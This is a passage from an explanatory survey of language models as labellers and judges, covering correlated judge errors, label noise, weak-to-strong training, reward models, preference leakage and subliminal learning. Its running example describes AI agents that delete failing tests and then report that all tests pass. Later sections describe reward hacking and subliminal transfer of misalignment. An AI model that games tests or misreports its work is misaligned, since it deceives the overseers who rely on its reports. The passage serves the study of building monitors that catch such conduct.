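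One such shared tendency appears in the grading of learners' essays. Human raters placed 36.3% of the items in the top two levels, but Jev and the language models each placed at most 4.2% there. Perhaps the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Jev and the models all grade more harshly than the human raters, so a vote among them can't correct the difference.

Shared training data is another possible cause. The Decider's published training code uses an OpenAI model to label some of the training examples, and a related model was one of the three language-model judges. Nobody outside Perplexity knows how many examples the OpenAI model labelled. A developer who trains one proposer on another's labels could create the same dependence.

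The researchers also tested cascades, in which a cheap judge answers every item and passes those it is unsure of to a more expensive judge. A cascade can be more accurate than the expensive judge only on items that the cheap judge gets right with confidence and the expensive judge gets wrong. Jev's best cascades had at most 14 such items in each graded set. With the cheaper language models as the second stage, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the test items. With stronger models as the second stage, the largest gain over the best judge in either price tier was 1.7 points.

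Cascades did save money. In the main runs, a Jev cascade that matched the best language model cost less than half as much on seven of the nine sets. AutoAnnotator, described earlier, also gained accuracy, perhaps because its large model, GPT-3.5-turbo, made more errors that its small classifiers could avoid.

### Contested labels and the choice of the best model

Wrong gold labels can make independent models look correlated. Suppose several models each mislabel 10% of yes-or-no items, independently of one another, but 5% of the gold labels are wrong. When a gold label is wrong, most of the models are right, and those models are all scored as wrong together. Each model's measured error rate is 14%, and any two models appear to err together on 5% of items. The measured correlation is (0.05 − 0.14²) / (0.14 × 0.86), or about 0.25. Nine independent models would then seem to be worth only three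 votes.

This is a fair objection to Kohli's MNLI results, because at least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. But even on those 179, the effective number of votes was only 2.67. It was 1.99 on RewardBench, whose answers are less open to dispute. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, several people rated 72 of Jev's 84 confident errors and disagreed on 62 of those 72. Human disagreement could explain many of those repeated errors, but not the ones on which all the raters agreed.

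*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) uses no human labels. It used language models as judges to predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users and measures which does better. Judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real outcomes. The test results are noisy too, but that alone wouldn't make the judges agree with each other.

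In practice, a developer needs gold labels to find the best single model. Kohli picked that model using the same items used to measure its accuracy, which slightly inflates the result, though hardly by enough to explain its lead of 6.5 points on SNLI. The best model also varied by task. On MNLI, the nine models averaged 67.5%, so a developer who chose one at random would have done 4.5 points worse, on average, than one who used the vote.

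A panel can also do better than any of its members. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check product data at Amazon, such as whether a product's description supports listing its colour as "silver". The 21 set-ups had a mean error correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes. Their majority vote still scored 95.0%, higher than any single set-up.

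The gold labels favoured the majority, however. A program had generated each product text with an intended label, and the researchers accepted that label as correct whenever the majority agreed with it, which covered 88.9% of the items. An expert decided the other 1,416 and sided with the majority on 786 (56%). A separate audit supports the panel better. An expert rejected 12 of 400 accepted labels, and none of the 100 on which all 21 set-ups had agreed. Those labels also matched the program's intended labels, though, and unanimity may mean more when a source other than the voters supports it.

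### Merging rules that allow for dependence

Some newer merging rules try to estimate how the judges depend on one another and discount repeated votes, without using gold labels.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, assume that scores reflect both an answer's true quality and hidden factors that sway many judges, such as its length. Their method has four steps:

1. It calculates how each pair of judges' scores vary together once the other judges' scores are taken into account.
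2. It splits this pattern into direct links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that affect many of them.
3. It decides which hidden factor is quality. By default, this is the strongest one, but a small set of human labels can settle the choice.
4. It estimates each answer's quality from that factor.

The main risk is in the third step. If the judges' strongest common tendency is to reward long answers, the method may measure length instead of quality.

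One version of *CARE* had lower errors than four simpler rules for combining scores on all six datasets with numerical scores. Its largest gain was a 26.8% lower error than a majority vote, but on that dataset its error was only 9% lower than that of plain averaging. The same version scored below the majority vote on three of the six datasets with categories or preferences. A second version, meant for such data, beat the majority vote on all six. Zhao and colleagues used 11 to 20 small models, and their main tables do not compare the results with the best single model.

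Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model from the physics of magnets. If J_j is 1 when judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise, the probability of a set of votes, given the true label y, is proportional to

exp(Σ h_j J_j + Σ W_jk J_j J_k),

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number h_j describes how readily judge j votes yes, and a positive W_jk means that judges j and k tend to vote yes together. Both can differ between items whose true answer is yes and items whose true answer is no. The pattern of agreement then becomes evidence in itself. If two judges often say yes together on honest transcripts but rarely do so on false claims, a joint yes from them should count for less than two separate votes.

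With six models, this method reached 90% accuracy on whether a passage answers a question, compared with 82% for weighted voting. It reached 79% on toxicity, compared with 72%, and 68% on the correctness of summaries, compared with 61%. These are large gains, but the main results again don't include the best single model. The method also needs a sizeable panel, because it estimates its numbers from the share of items that show each possible pattern of votes. With six judges, it has 43 numbers to estimate from 63 independent shares. With three, it has 13 to estimate from only seven.

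Kohli argues that methods like *CARE* face the same limit as other rules but did not test them. Results from both methods suggest they can recover some of what a majority vote loses. They can't recover everything, because a rule that uses only the votes must treat identical sets of votes alike. If nine models all answer "contradiction" on several items, some of those labels may be wrong, but the votes don't show which.

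### Which differences between models help

Different models usually help more than different prompts for one model. In *SynthAVE*, three models with one prompt each scored 91.8%, while one model with three prompts scored 89.9%. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), using three judges that differed only in model reduced bias by 27.9% on sentiment and 18.6% on toxicity, more than varying the rating scale or the detail of the prompt. In Kohli's test, new wording and a different order of labels left the effective number of votes almost unchanged, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it from 2.18 to 1.94.

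Whether two models come from the same company is a poor guide to how similar their errors will be. Among Kohli's nine models, the mean error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and the least similar was Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, at 0.16. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model shared more errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. It also tested replacing a single judge with teams of proposers and an auditor. The team whose errors least resembled the judge's gained 10.0 points, and the team whose errors most resembled the judge's gained 3.0, but only six teams were tested.

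Asking a different question can also make errors less likely to coincide, even with a single model, as in the image-tagging system described earlier. Human annotators can add variety too. Kohli estimated that ten of them were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models.

Ideally, the proposers' errors should also differ from the student's. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The students improved by 7.4 points on average and gained more on tasks where their mistakes had differed from the labeller's. This link weakened but remained after the researchers adjusted for the difference in accuracy.

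A developer can measure the correlation directly on gold labels. Kohli's estimates stabilised after 200 to 300 items. Without gold labels, disagreement still proves that at least one model is wrong. However, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that the models can all be wrong even when they agree.

The correlation between two proposers' errors can matter more than the accuracy of the second. Suppose the developer of the transcript monitor wants to add a second proposer and use the union of the two sets of flags. One candidate has the same 80% recall as the first proposer, and its errors correlate with the first's at 0.6. Another has only 70% recall, but a correlation of 0.1. Both have a 5% false alarm rate. The union catches 864 false claims with the first candidate and 922 with the second. It also contains more wrong flags with the second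 candidate, 835 instead of 621, so that candidate is the better choice only if a reviewer will check the flags before training.

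## What do wrong labels do to the model trained on them?

Wrong labels do much less harm when they are random than when they follow a pattern. A model trained on many similar items learns their most common label, so scattered mistakes have little effect. But if most items of one kind have the same wrong label, the model learns the wrong label. A model can therefore be more accurate than its labeller overall and still copy the labeller's most consistent mistakes.

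### Why random errors cancel out

A student can't treat each item separately, because training adjusts one set of parameters to fit all of them. Suppose it gives label 1 the same probability p for all items of one kind, and a share q of those items are labelled 1. Its average cross-entropy loss is lowest when p = q. If the true label is always 1 and random mistakes turn 20% of the labels into 0, the student learns to predict 1 with a probability of 0.8, so it is less confident but still makes the right decision.

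A noise matrix extends this to any number of labels. Its entry T_ij is the probability that an item whose true label is i receives the label j, as in the confusion matrices of the Dawid-Skene model. The true label still wins if

T_ii > T_ij for every other label j.

With two labels, the error rate must be below 50% for each true label. With ten labels and evenly spread mistakes, the labels need to be right only slightly more than 10% of the time. *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (Fujimura, Dohi and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which an image classifier stayed above 90% accuracy after researchers added 100 noisy labels for every original one.

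The condition is too lenient in practice because it assumes plenty of data and a clear true label for every item. Label errors more easily change the model's verdict on borderline items. Suppose each transcript in a group of similar ones has a probability t of containing a false claim. A proposer with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate flags a share 0.8t + 0.05(1 − t) of them, which exceeds one half only if t is above 0.6. A monitor trained on these labels would therefore pass a transcript that is 55% likely to contain a false claim.

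### The same error rate with different results

The condition also has to hold for each kind of item, because it can hold on average and still fail for one kind. In the transcript example, suppose 250 of the 1,000 false claims come from agents that deleted failing tests and then reported that all tests pass. A labeller marks 200 of the 1,000 false claims as honest and labels every honest transcript correctly. The table compares random mistakes with mistakes that all fall on the deleted-test cases. The comparison assumes a student that can tell the kinds apart and learns the most common label for each.

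| | Random mistakes | Mistakes on deleted-test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels among the 750 other false claims | 80% | 100% |
| Correct labels among the 250 deleted-test cases | 80% | 20% |
| False claims the labeller catches | 800 | 800 |
| False claims the student catches | 1,000 | 750 |

The student corrects all of the labeller's errors when they are random, but does worse than the labeller when they are concentrated, because it also learns to ignore the 50 correct labels on deleted-test cases.

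The noise matrix is the same in both columns, so a correction based on it treats them the same. Loss correction, a common method, applies the matrix to the student's prediction before comparing it with the label. Here it would compare the labels with 0.8t, where t is the student's estimate of the probability that the transcript contains a false claim. For random mistakes, the best fit is 0.8t = 0.8, which restores t to 1. For the concentrated mistakes on deleted-test cases, the best fit is 0.8t = 0.2, so t is only 0.25 and the student still passes them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) calls this kind of correction brittle for reward models because the matrix is hard to estimate accurately.

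### The pattern in model-made errors

Models' labelling mistakes are not random. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared model-made mistakes with artificial ones on a task with nine kinds of relationship between words. They trained the same small classifier on each set of labels and tested it on correct labels. The accuracy given for Llama's labels comes from the test set.

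| Source of the mistakes | Labels right | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to any other category | 50% | 65.1% |
| Changes that depend on the item's features | 50% | 59.8% |
| Changes to one particular other category | 50% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 47.5% | 51.6% |

Random changes spread the wrong labels over eight categories, so the right label is still easily the most common. When all the wrong labels for a category go to one other category, the right and wrong labels are equally common, and the student can't learn from them which is right. Llama's labels fall in between. It labelled some categories well and others badly, and other models confused similar pairs of categories. With labels from four other models, the student's accuracy ranged from 0.4 points below the labeller's to 7.6 points above it, compared with a 15-point gain for random changes.

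Fujimura and colleagues measured more directly how much a pattern in the wrong labels harms the student. GPT-4o sorted plots of 9,000 signals into ten shapes, such as "linear increase" and "sigmoid", and 81.7% of its labels were correct. A student trained on those labels reached 93.1% accuracy on new signals, compared with 80.2% for GPT-4o. When the labels were instead 80% correct with random mistakes, the student reached 99.5%. The pattern in GPT-4o's mistakes therefore caused most of the errors made by the student trained on its labels.

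Signals with the shape of a cubic function show both outcomes. GPT-4o labelled some of them concave, convex or Gaussian, but it labelled most similar signals correctly, and the student mostly learned the right answer. GPT-4o also labelled nearly all the cubic signals with one appearance as sigmoid, and the student did the same. These signals are clean and synthetic, which probably makes it easier than usual for a student to learn the right answer despite scattered mistakes. Even here, the student did worse than the noise-matrix condition implies. When 40% of labels were correct and the mistakes were spread at random over nine wrong answers, the correct label was still by far the most common, but the student averaged 47.2%.

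On a benchmark for detecting unsupported statements in AI answers, a higher share of wrong labels did not always lead to a lower score. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a 7-billion-parameter detector on human labels and on four noisy versions of them. Its F1 was 0.663 with the human labels and 0.631 with random mistakes in 15% of them. When the same share of mistakes came from annotators who had disagreed with the majority, F1 was 0.632 or 0.638, depending on how the researchers picked them. With a language model's labels, about 25% of which were wrong, F1 was 0.643.

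The paper's introduction describes mistakes that depend on the item as especially harmful, but its training results show no clear difference. One possible reason is that annotators disagree on borderline answers, perhaps in different directions, so their mistakes could depend on the item without forming a rule that a student model can learn.

Faulty test labels can hide the damage that wrong training labels do to a model. A detector built by prompting a language model with a few examples scored 0.929 against model-made labels but 0.692 against human ones.

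### How a student can beat its labeller

A student can also correct its labels because it already knows something about the task. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new items, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap the larger model closed:

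(student's accuracy − labeller's accuracy) / (ceiling − labeller's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the labeller scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. For reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

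Burns and colleagues also tested when students copy mistakes. They compared random mistakes with those of a labeller that relied on a subset of the student's own features, keeping the error rates the same. The student improved substantially on the random mistakes but hardly at all on the ones it could reproduce. In a more extreme test, they added the labeller's verdict to every prompt, so the student could match the labels by repeating it. Students then recovered almost none of the gap. This suggests that a labelling pipeline should remove any trace of the labeller's verdict from the items before training.

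Larger students agreed less with the labeller's mistakes, perhaps because a much smaller model's mistakes are hard for them to fit. But students copied more of the mistakes when they were trained for longer. When the labeller was much weaker than the student, accuracy on the reward-modelling task often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on that task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak required correct labels.

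Burns and colleagues got a larger gain by changing the training loss. They replaced part of each label with the student's own confident prediction, so that the student could disagree with the labeller. With the weakest labeller and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little or did harm when the labeller and student were close in ability, and the student's confident predictions can also be wrong.

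Later theory supports much of this account. According to *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), several analyses find that the student improves when it can't fit the labeller's mistakes, and that the gain grows with the mismatch between the two models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the labeller must be accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training on its labels makes the student overfit to them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that in most explanations the student has some structural advantage, such as more capacity or an early stop. It uses simple linear models to study another factor, the number of freshly labelled items.

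Newer methods try to decide for each item whether to rely on the student or the labeller. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) checks whether the student can already answer the item, and *Trust Functions* (2026) learns when to rely on the labeller. *Trust Functions* also notes that students trained on weak labels still perform worse than those trained on correct ones, and that confidently wrong labels do the most harm when the student is given new kinds of items.

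In most labelling pipelines, the student is smaller than the labeller, so it has less prior knowledge to counteract wrong labels. It can still average out scattered mistakes, as the student trained on GPT-4o's labels did.

### Judging labels by the model they train

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared sources of labels by training a model on each. The work comes from the team behind the Qwen models. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so it needs a label for every step. The researchers compared three sources:

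- Monte Carlo estimation has a model finish the solution eight times from a given step. The step counts as correct if at least one attempt reaches the right final answer.
- A language-model judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reads the solution and looks for the first wrong step.
- Human annotators label the steps, in an existing dataset called PRM800K.

The students then had to find the first wrong step in new solutions or report that there was none. The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on correct ones. The average covers four sets of problems, including the two in the table.

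| Labels | Training items | School problems | Olympiad-level problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The student model trained on human labels performed best, with less than a third of the data. Monte Carlo labels worked well on easy problems but failed on hard ones, because the method measures whether a model can still reach the answer from a step, not whether the step is right. Suppose the method makes eight attempts from each step, and the problem is so hard that only 10% of attempts from a correct step succeed. There is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight fail and the correct step gets the label "wrong". If the model also recovers from a false step in 10% of attempts, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight succeeds and the false step gets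 the label "correct".

Such mistakes are common on hard problems. According to a summary of the benchmark on Hugging Face, more than half of the olympiad-level solutions with a correct answer reached it through a flawed process. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) also finds that "correct" labels based on few successful attempts are the least reliable.

The labels rank in the opposite order on a different test. When each student picked the best of eight solutions, the average share of right final answers was 65.9% with Monte Carlo labels, 65.3% with the judge's labels and 64.9% with human labels. This test counts a right answer even if the steps are wrong. A majority vote among the eight solutions scored 66.2%, higher than all three students.

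Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which Monte Carlo estimation and the judge placed the first error at the same step, which was about 40% of them. The student trained on these solutions was much better than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and about as good as the one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter reduced the training data needed but not the amount of labelling, since both methods had to label every solution first.

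The final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on filtered data from a larger collection, scored 73.5. The judge, one of its labellers, scored 61.2. The 12-point difference can't be credited to the filter alone, because the final model also had more data.

Later studies try to repair Monte Carlo labels as well as filter them. *SCAN* (2025) treats the labels as noisy and removes some of the noise during annotation and training. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) adjusts for cases where a model recovers from an earlier error, which makes a false step look correct, and then refines the labels over several rounds. *DC-W2S* (2026), on biological reasoning, looks for agreement both among labellers and among the labels of similar steps. Comparing the labels of similar items can expose an isolated mistake, but it would probably miss GPT-4o's error on the cubic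 signals, because nearly all the neighbouring signals had the same wrong label.

### Reward errors that training seeks out

A monitor's mistakes matter in proportion to how often the relevant transcripts occur. A reward model's mistakes matter more, because the system it trains generates its own outputs and learns to produce more of those that score well. Suppose 1% of an assistant's answers contain a flaw that the reward model wrongly gives its highest score. If the developer generates 100 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one of the 100 contains the flaw. Reinforcement learning also makes the flawed answers more common in the next round.

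Process reward models can miss wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. On such solutions, Zhang and colleagues' final 7-billion-parameter model found the error 53.9% of the time, and the model trained on PRM800K found it 38.2% of the time. A model trained with either as its reward could earn high scores for invalid steps that lead to a right answer.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, studied a simpler case, in which the reward comes from an answer key that contains mistakes. For each problem, the model writes several solutions, and each receives an advantage,

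A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely.

If the answer in the key is wrong and none of the solutions matches it, every reward and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from that problem. But if one solution in eight matches the wrong answer, its advantage is about 2.65, while the other seven get −0.38, even if some of them are right. The harmful mistakes in a key are therefore the ones the model is already inclined to make. A model-made key may contain many of those, because models tend to share errors.

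Wrong labels lower a model's accuracy even when the model never reproduces them. Yang and colleagues replaced part of the answer key for 800 maths problems with wrong answers that the model was unlikely to give. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 44.5% on six benchmarks when 10% of the key was wrong, and 36.1% when half of it was.

Their remedy replaces a label with the model's own most common answer if that answer has stayed the same over training and become steadily more frequent. It relies on an early phase of training in which learning from correct labels also improves accuracy on the mislabelled problems. With half the labels wrong, the remedy raised the average from 36.1% to 44.9%. It could fail on problems where the model's most common answer is wrong but stable.

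### Keeping several candidate labels

A pipeline can reduce the harm by preserving uncertainty about a label. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, asked GPT-3.5 for every plausible category instead of a single one. On three datasets, the candidates included the right category 14 to 27 percentage points more often than the single answer was correct.

A small student model then learns to choose among the candidates, starting with equal weight on each and updating the weights from its own predictions. If it gives two candidates probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, their new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The method sets aside items for which the student's most probable category is outside the list, and brings them back with the student's label if the student becomes confident enough.

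Asking for all candidate labels instead of a single label raised the student's accuracy from 81.0% to 87.8% on question types and from 72.4% to 76.0% on banking queries. Training on human labels still gave higher accuracy, at 97.8% and 93.3% respectively. Across six datasets, the gains from asking for all candidates ranged from about half a percentage point to nearly seven, though part of them may come from the method's other filters.

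Xia and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified student that learns from the labeller's two best guesses. It can fit all the data correctly as long as, for every true label c and wrong label c′,

R_cc′ + Σ R_ci < 1,

where R_ci is the probability that label c turns into i, and the sum runs over all the wrong labels. Because the sum equals one minus the probability of a right label, this is the earlier condition that the truth must be more common than any single mistake. A student that learns from single labels needs an extra margin. The proof assumes that mistakes depend only on the true category, so it gives no protection against mistakes on one kind of item within a category.

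Candidate labels can also come from similar items. Ye and colleagues used the labels of each text's neighbours to refine doubtful labels during training. This raised the accuracy of a student trained on Llama's labels for word relationships from 51.6% to 64.3%.

### Soft labels and dropped items

Soft labels are another way to record uncertainty. If two of three proposers flag a transcript, its label could be 0.67 instead of 1. This suits borderline items, as long as the number measures the property being labelled. Zhang and colleagues tried using the share of successful Monte Carlo attempts as a soft label. Before filtering, soft and hard labels produced equally good students, perhaps because so many labels were wrong. After filtering, hard labels were clearly better. Attempts that continue from a correct step in a hard problem might succeed only three times out of eight, and a label of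 0.375 would train the student to treat the step as probably wrong. With only eight attempts, the share also varies a lot by chance.

Dropping disputed items removes many scattered mistakes, but it can make a systematic mistake more common among the labels that remain. Suppose two proposers each label 80% of ordinary false claims correctly, with independent errors. They are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so 94% of the labels they agree on are right. If each of them instead mislabels 80% of the deleted-test cases, then by the same arithmetic 94% of the labels they agree on for those cases are wrong.

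The correctly labelled hard items that the filter drops also matter for training. Burns and colleagues trained models on correctly labelled chess puzzles below various difficulty cutoffs. The models improved on the full range of puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than without training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, including harder items generally raised accuracy, even when the number of items stayed the same.

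How much data to drop depends on how bad the labels are. When Burns and colleagues kept only the 5–20% of items on which the labeller was most confident, student models improved if the labels were about 60% accurate. The benefit disappeared once accuracy reached 70–80%. A developer whose labels are more accurate than that can keep the disputed transcripts with several candidate labels each, or pay for a better label on each.

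## Can labels pass on a model's preferences or hidden traits?

Labels can pass on more than the judgments they record, though much less than written text can. A student model can learn its labeller's stylistic preferences and leniency towards related models, even if a person checking each label would accept them all. In small experiments, student models have also learned traits unrelated to the task, such as a preference for a particular animal, mostly when the labeller and student started from the same model.

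### Taste and leniency

Many items have more than one defensible label. If two answers are equally correct, a labelling model biased towards bullet points may always choose the one that has them. Each choice is defensible, but a reward model trained on thousands of them learns to score bullet points highly.

Leniency towards related models can spread in the same way. In the last section, a monitor trained on one proposer's labels flagged borderline transcripts only if they were more than 60% likely to contain a false claim. Suppose that proposer's recall falls from 80% to 70% when the agent belongs to its own model family. By the same arithmetic, a monitor that can recognise the family's style would flag that family's borderline transcripts only if they were more than about 69% likely to contain a false claim.

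Judges seem to favour answers from other models in their own family, as well as their own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measured this family effect and found that judges also assigned higher probabilities to the wording of those answers. Adjusting for these probabilities reduced the measured effect by 61%, so much of it may be a preference for familiar text.

### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a student model is graded by the model that produced its training data, or by a related model. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a student on each set of answers, then had the three models judge pairs of these students on two benchmarks.

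Let WR(i, j) be the win rate of the student trained on model i's data when model j is the judge. The average over the two judges is

AVG(i, j) = [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)] / 2,

and the preference leakage score is

½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)].

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins, and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. If the judges agree, the score is zero.

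These scores are for Mistral 7B students trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between the data's source and the judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Source trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

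The low score in the last row may be partly due to the judges, which were older and probably less consistent. The score also can't show which of two judges is biased, because it only measures how far they disagree in favour of their own students. Scores ranged from 16.4% to 27.9% when Gemini was one of the two models, but were close to zero for the pair GPT-4o and Llama. Perhaps those two have similar preferences, so neither appears to favour its own student.

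Style explains part of the leakage. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify which of three students wrote an answer was right 82.4% of the time. A monitor could plausibly learn to recognise a model family too.

All these students learned from written answers. When students trained instead on the models' choices between two answers, the score was 5.2% rather than 23.6%, so the choices passed on some of the judges' taste, but far less than the written answers did.

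### When a relative of the labeller grades the student

Leakage can make a student look better than it is, because the grader rewards habits the student learned from a model related to the grader. Shared mistakes have the same effect when the labels are categories instead of written answers. In the last section's example, the student copied the labeller's mistakes on deleted-test cases and caught only 750 of the 1,000 false claims, a recall of 75%. A grader that made the same mistakes as the labeller would recognise only 800 of the false claims, so the student's measured recall would be 750 out of 800, or 94%.

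The same grader would give a better monitor a lower score. If a monitor caught all 1,000 false claims without any false alarms, the grader would count 200 of its flags as wrong, giving it a measured precision of 80% and an F1 of 89%. The monitor that misses every deleted-test case has an F1 of 97%, so a developer who trusted these scores would keep the worse monitor.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered, a student model acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes their main experiment, in which a teacher model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to love owls too. Cloud's team had filtered the data to remove references to the trait. They found similar effects with computer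 code and written reasoning, and a teacher could also pass on misalignment, a tendency towards harmful behaviour.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and extended it to actors and politicians. Each student trained on 10,000 filtered sequences, and a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the control named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers. A student trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher did so in about 78%. Inspecting the numbers would not have revealed the cause. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones.

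The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma, almost absent in Ministral 8B, and weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. After training on the animal data, Qwen gave a clean one-animal answer only about half the time, down from 99%, so the training had disrupted more than one preference.

### Why the starting model matters

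A mathematical result explains how unrelated data can carry a trait. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If training minimises half the squared difference, the student's first step changes its parameters by about ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The product of this step with the teacher's change is

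Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Whatever the prompts are about, the student's step has a component in the teacher's direction unless the change leaves no trace in the outputs. If Δ was itself a training step that strengthened the trait, the student's step strengthens it too.

The proof covers only the start of training, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change. The proof also requires the teacher and student to start with the same parameters, since a change that gives one model a preference for owls may have a quite different effect on another.

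Blank and colleagues found a more specific mechanism, in which the teacher's instruction to love an animal acts roughly like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations. Training on the teacher's output gives the student a similar vector. Undoing the student's change in that direction removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, so the traces one model leaves in the numbers it generates usually have little effect on another.

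Both parts of this account have exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover many subjects. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that students could acquire abilities as well as preferences. On a letter-counting task, the best steering vector raised accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8%, but the strongest subliminal transfer reached 59.8%. The students still did worse than their teachers.

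Whether a trait transfers also depends on the training method. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer was typically absent when training could change all of a model's parameters. It was often strong under low-rank adaptation, a method that needs fewer computing resources and restricts the changes training can make. More data also strengthened it. However, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) produced transfer without low-rank adaptation by applying a steering vector directly to the teacher, so training all the parameters doesn't reliably prevent transfer.

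### Traits passed on through choices and scores

In most of these experiments, the teacher wrote the training data. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trait could pass through preference labels alone. For each prompt, a neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five sequences of numbers. Another copy, the judge, calculated how much more probable each sequence became when the judge's instructions said that it loved cats. The sequence with the largest increase was labelled as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected, and the student trained on these pairs.

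The student gave "cat" a higher probability than a control student did on 80% of test questions, but on only 2% with the labels reversed. For lions, the figures were 96% and 4%. For pandas, they were 44% and 28%, so the intended preference for pandas did not clearly pass on.

This setup makes it unusually easy to pass on a trait. The judge's internal probabilities reveal small preferences that an ordinary verdict might not show. Choosing the best and worst of five sequences also gives 20 possible outcomes per prompt, or about 4.3 bits of information, although the final label is a single choice between two answers. When the judge instead had to name one of two sequences, the results were weak and often went in the wrong direction. The student trained on the judge's choices never gave cats a higher probability than the student trained on the reversed choices did.

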